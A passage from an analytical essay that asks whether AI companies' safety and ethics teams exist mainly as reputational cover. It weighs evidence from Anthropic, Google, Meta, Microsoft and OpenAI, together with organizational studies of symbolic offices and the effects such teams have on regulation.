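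Outside review weakens the premise that outsiders can't see inside these companies, but so far it does so mainly at one company, and only as far as that company allows. Companies with the least to hide may also be the most willing to invite reviewers.

### What authority costs, and who pays

The power to say no can prevent costly mistakes, as it did at the European bank that required a second approval for risky mortgages. But the bank itself bore the losses from bad loans. When a chatbot gradually harms its users, the losses fall mostly on people outside the company, so giving a team that power may cost the developer money even if it would benefit society.

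Anthropic has still made some sacrifices for safety. In October 2026, Amodei replied publicly to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed several of the company's actions that seemed to contradict its stated aims. Amodei said that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, blocked a wide range of biology questions, delayed its Mythos model, and refused to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that these were large sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

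Economists call such steps costly signals, because a company that cared only about appearances would choose something cheaper. Amodei's list therefore supports the premise that real safety measures are costly but counts against the conclusion that companies will avoid them. But it doesn't show that Anthropic's safety staff have authority. An executive who cares about safety can delay a model without giving anyone else the power to do so, and the next executive may care less about safety.

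Calvin's list included Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause training, which Amodei defended as necessary for flexibility. But we would expect the same decision if the cover argument were right, because the company would pay for many individual measures while keeping the right to decide each time.

### How a symbolic office can gain power

Some of the people a company hires for show will take the job seriously. *From Ritual to Reality* (András Tilcsik, 2010) describes a similar case at a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency formally adopted rules for setting budgets, but officials kept setting budgets at their own discretion. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people with the right training, and they believed in the new method. As they grew in number and rose to better positions, the agency began to set its budgets by the rules.

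Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American elementary school that had an accountability policy on paper but let teachers run their classrooms much as they liked. Then a new principal began to enforce the policy. Teachers who had worked comfortably for years no longer knew what counted as good work, and they fought back. An AI company that suddenly began enforcing its ethics principles might have a similar fight with its product managers.

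Each study describes a single organization, so they show that symbolic offices can gain power but not how often they do. The agency gave its new staff time to rise. Ethics staff at technology companies have rarely had that time because the companies reorganize their teams so often.

Still, staff do win some changes. Google's reviewers got the company to stop two image models from producing pictures of people, and an ethics team in Ahlawat and colleagues' study got stricter limits on part of a generative AI product. People who think these teams are cover can reply that even a token team needs a few successes to be believable. This reply is partly fair, but if both successes and failures count as evidence of cover, nothing could count against the charge.

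A better test is whether a team wins changes that require the company to give something up and that outsiders were unlikely to notice. Google's restriction comes fairly close to passing, since it covered even internal tests and rival models had no such limit. Google published the story itself, though. Unpublished stories would be better evidence, but staff who have signed non-disclosure agreements can't easily tell them.

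Evidence on the other side has a similar problem. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The figure doesn't show what share of recommendations met that fate, since an auditor who had 50 carried out and one rejected could be among the 80%.

### Whether the teams delay regulation

Wagner's and Ochigame's concern about regulation leads to a stronger claim, that safety and ethics teams do more harm than good because they delay laws. A team that is mostly for show might do no harm except waste money on salaries. The stronger claim is true only if legislators would otherwise have passed a law, the teams helped persuade them not to, and that law would have prevented more harm than the teams did.

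The European Union and three American states have passed AI laws even though AI companies had safety teams. Nobody can say whether these laws would have come sooner or been stricter without those teams. For example, a legislator considering mandatory tests might have turned to another bill after hearing from a company's head of safety that 30 people already run them.

The teams may have influenced the content of these laws more than their timing. Several companies had voluntarily written safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. These frameworks gave legislators a model, which probably made the law easier to pass. Edelman found a similar pattern in employment law, where companies' own practices became the standard for judging them. SB 53 would fit Ochigame's middle possibility of moderate rules that companies can accept.

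Anthropic's record doesn't clearly support either side, and the claim of net harm remains plausible but unproven. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. But Calvin criticized the company for giving Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law and, in his view, make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. A reputation for safety could help a company persuade lawmakers to consider either kind of proposal.

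### Hiring, authority and cuts under pressure

If these teams exist mainly as cover, companies should respond to changes in public pressure in predictable ways, some of which differ from what one would expect of a company that sincerely wanted to prevent harm.

| Change in circumstances | What the cover argument predicts | What some companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure rises | More visible staff, but little new authority | Google and Facebook set up teams in 2018 after a protest and a scandal; Facebook's product teams didn't have to use its team's bias tool |
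| Pressure falls, or a powerful audience turns hostile | Cuts, or new names | Google removed "equity" from a research team's web page in 2025 |
| Competitors speed up | Powerless teams survive, because they delay nothing | Microsoft broke up Ethics and Society while rushing to release OpenAI's models |
| Outsiders can check decisions | Real authority, or no team | Meta kept a compulsory privacy review under a legal agreement; OpenAI slowed Astra under a published threshold |

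The hiring fits the argument, but a sincere company might also hire after a scandal showed it had a problem. Facebook's Responsible AI team is stronger evidence, because its funding tracked a political accusation more closely than it tracked the company's own evidence of harm.

Microsoft's case is harder to explain with this argument. A team purely for show costs only its salaries, however fast competitors move. In the invented example, doubling the cost of delays wouldn't reduce the value of a powerless team. If Microsoft's executives did break up Ethics and Society to move faster, they must have thought it was slowing something down or that its members would be more useful elsewhere. But the company still had the Office of Responsible AI to show regulators.

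The timing of other closures is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, about two weeks after it attended an international summit on AI safety in Britain. OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, days before the next summit, in Seoul. If these teams were useful for making the companies look responsible, the companies had reason to keep them while governments were paying attention.

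One explanation is that a team kept for appearances loses its value under scrutiny. In the invented example, suppose reporters and officials are so suspicious that a visible team brings in only $4 million a year. The team costs $5 million in salaries, so it would no longer be worth keeping, even if nobody exposed it. Companies may also have expected the cuts to draw less attention, since many became public only through leaks. And Elon Musk, who dismissed Twitter's ethics team, probably cared very little about the approval of people who admired such teams.

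These explanations are plausible, but they make the argument harder to test. If companies can close a team because they face little outside scrutiny or because they face a lot, a closure alone is weak evidence of why the team existed. Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team had also just resigned when the company closed it, which could explain the timing even if reputation played no part.

The evidence on authority is better. Meta's privacy reviewers and OpenAI's testers had more say where outsiders could check what the company did, which fits the argument. Google is an exception, because it restricted its own employees' testing of its image models even though outsiders would hardly have noticed if it hadn't.

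On this evidence, most of these teams probably do not exist mainly to make the company look responsible, though some probably do at times. Reputation seems to explain when companies hire safety staff better than it explains what those staff do. Google's move of its responsibility team in 2026 could fit either view, and we would need a record of the team's later objections to tell which.

### Whether to dismiss the work or join it

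Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) against dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse it. She argued that companies that use ethics to protect themselves and critics who reject it as a sham both treat it as a mere tool. Moral reasoning also has value in itself as a way to work out what people owe each other. Critics need it too, since they can't explain what is wrong with ethics washing without saying what a company ought to do.

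If outsiders treat every safety team as fake, companies also have one less reason to give anyone the power to stop a launch, because they gain no more trust from a team with real power than from one without it. Criticism that distinguishes between teams gives companies a reason to improve. METR's reviews begin to make a similar distinction between strong and weak safety claims.

Researchers who worry about AI face this question personally, because a respected researcher's name helps make a team visible. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, urged 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. His reasons included OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team and the agreements that had kept departing employees from criticizing the company. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI jobs that it thought could help with safety or security.

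The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 to work on how its Claude models should behave, although he thought the technology AI companies were building had a substantial chance of destroying humanity's future. People who make this choice can argue that if they stay away, the company will hire someone who cares less. The agency Tilcsik studied changed because it hired believers. But OpenAI's Superalignment team was full of believers and had a co-founder to speak for it, and it still couldn't get the chips it had been promised.

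Researchers inside a company have some power that outsiders lack, because their reputations help the company look responsible and they can withdraw that help by resigning. Leike's resignation did OpenAI more visible damage than years of essays on ethics washing. But the threat to resign works only if researchers can afford to leave and to talk about it afterward.
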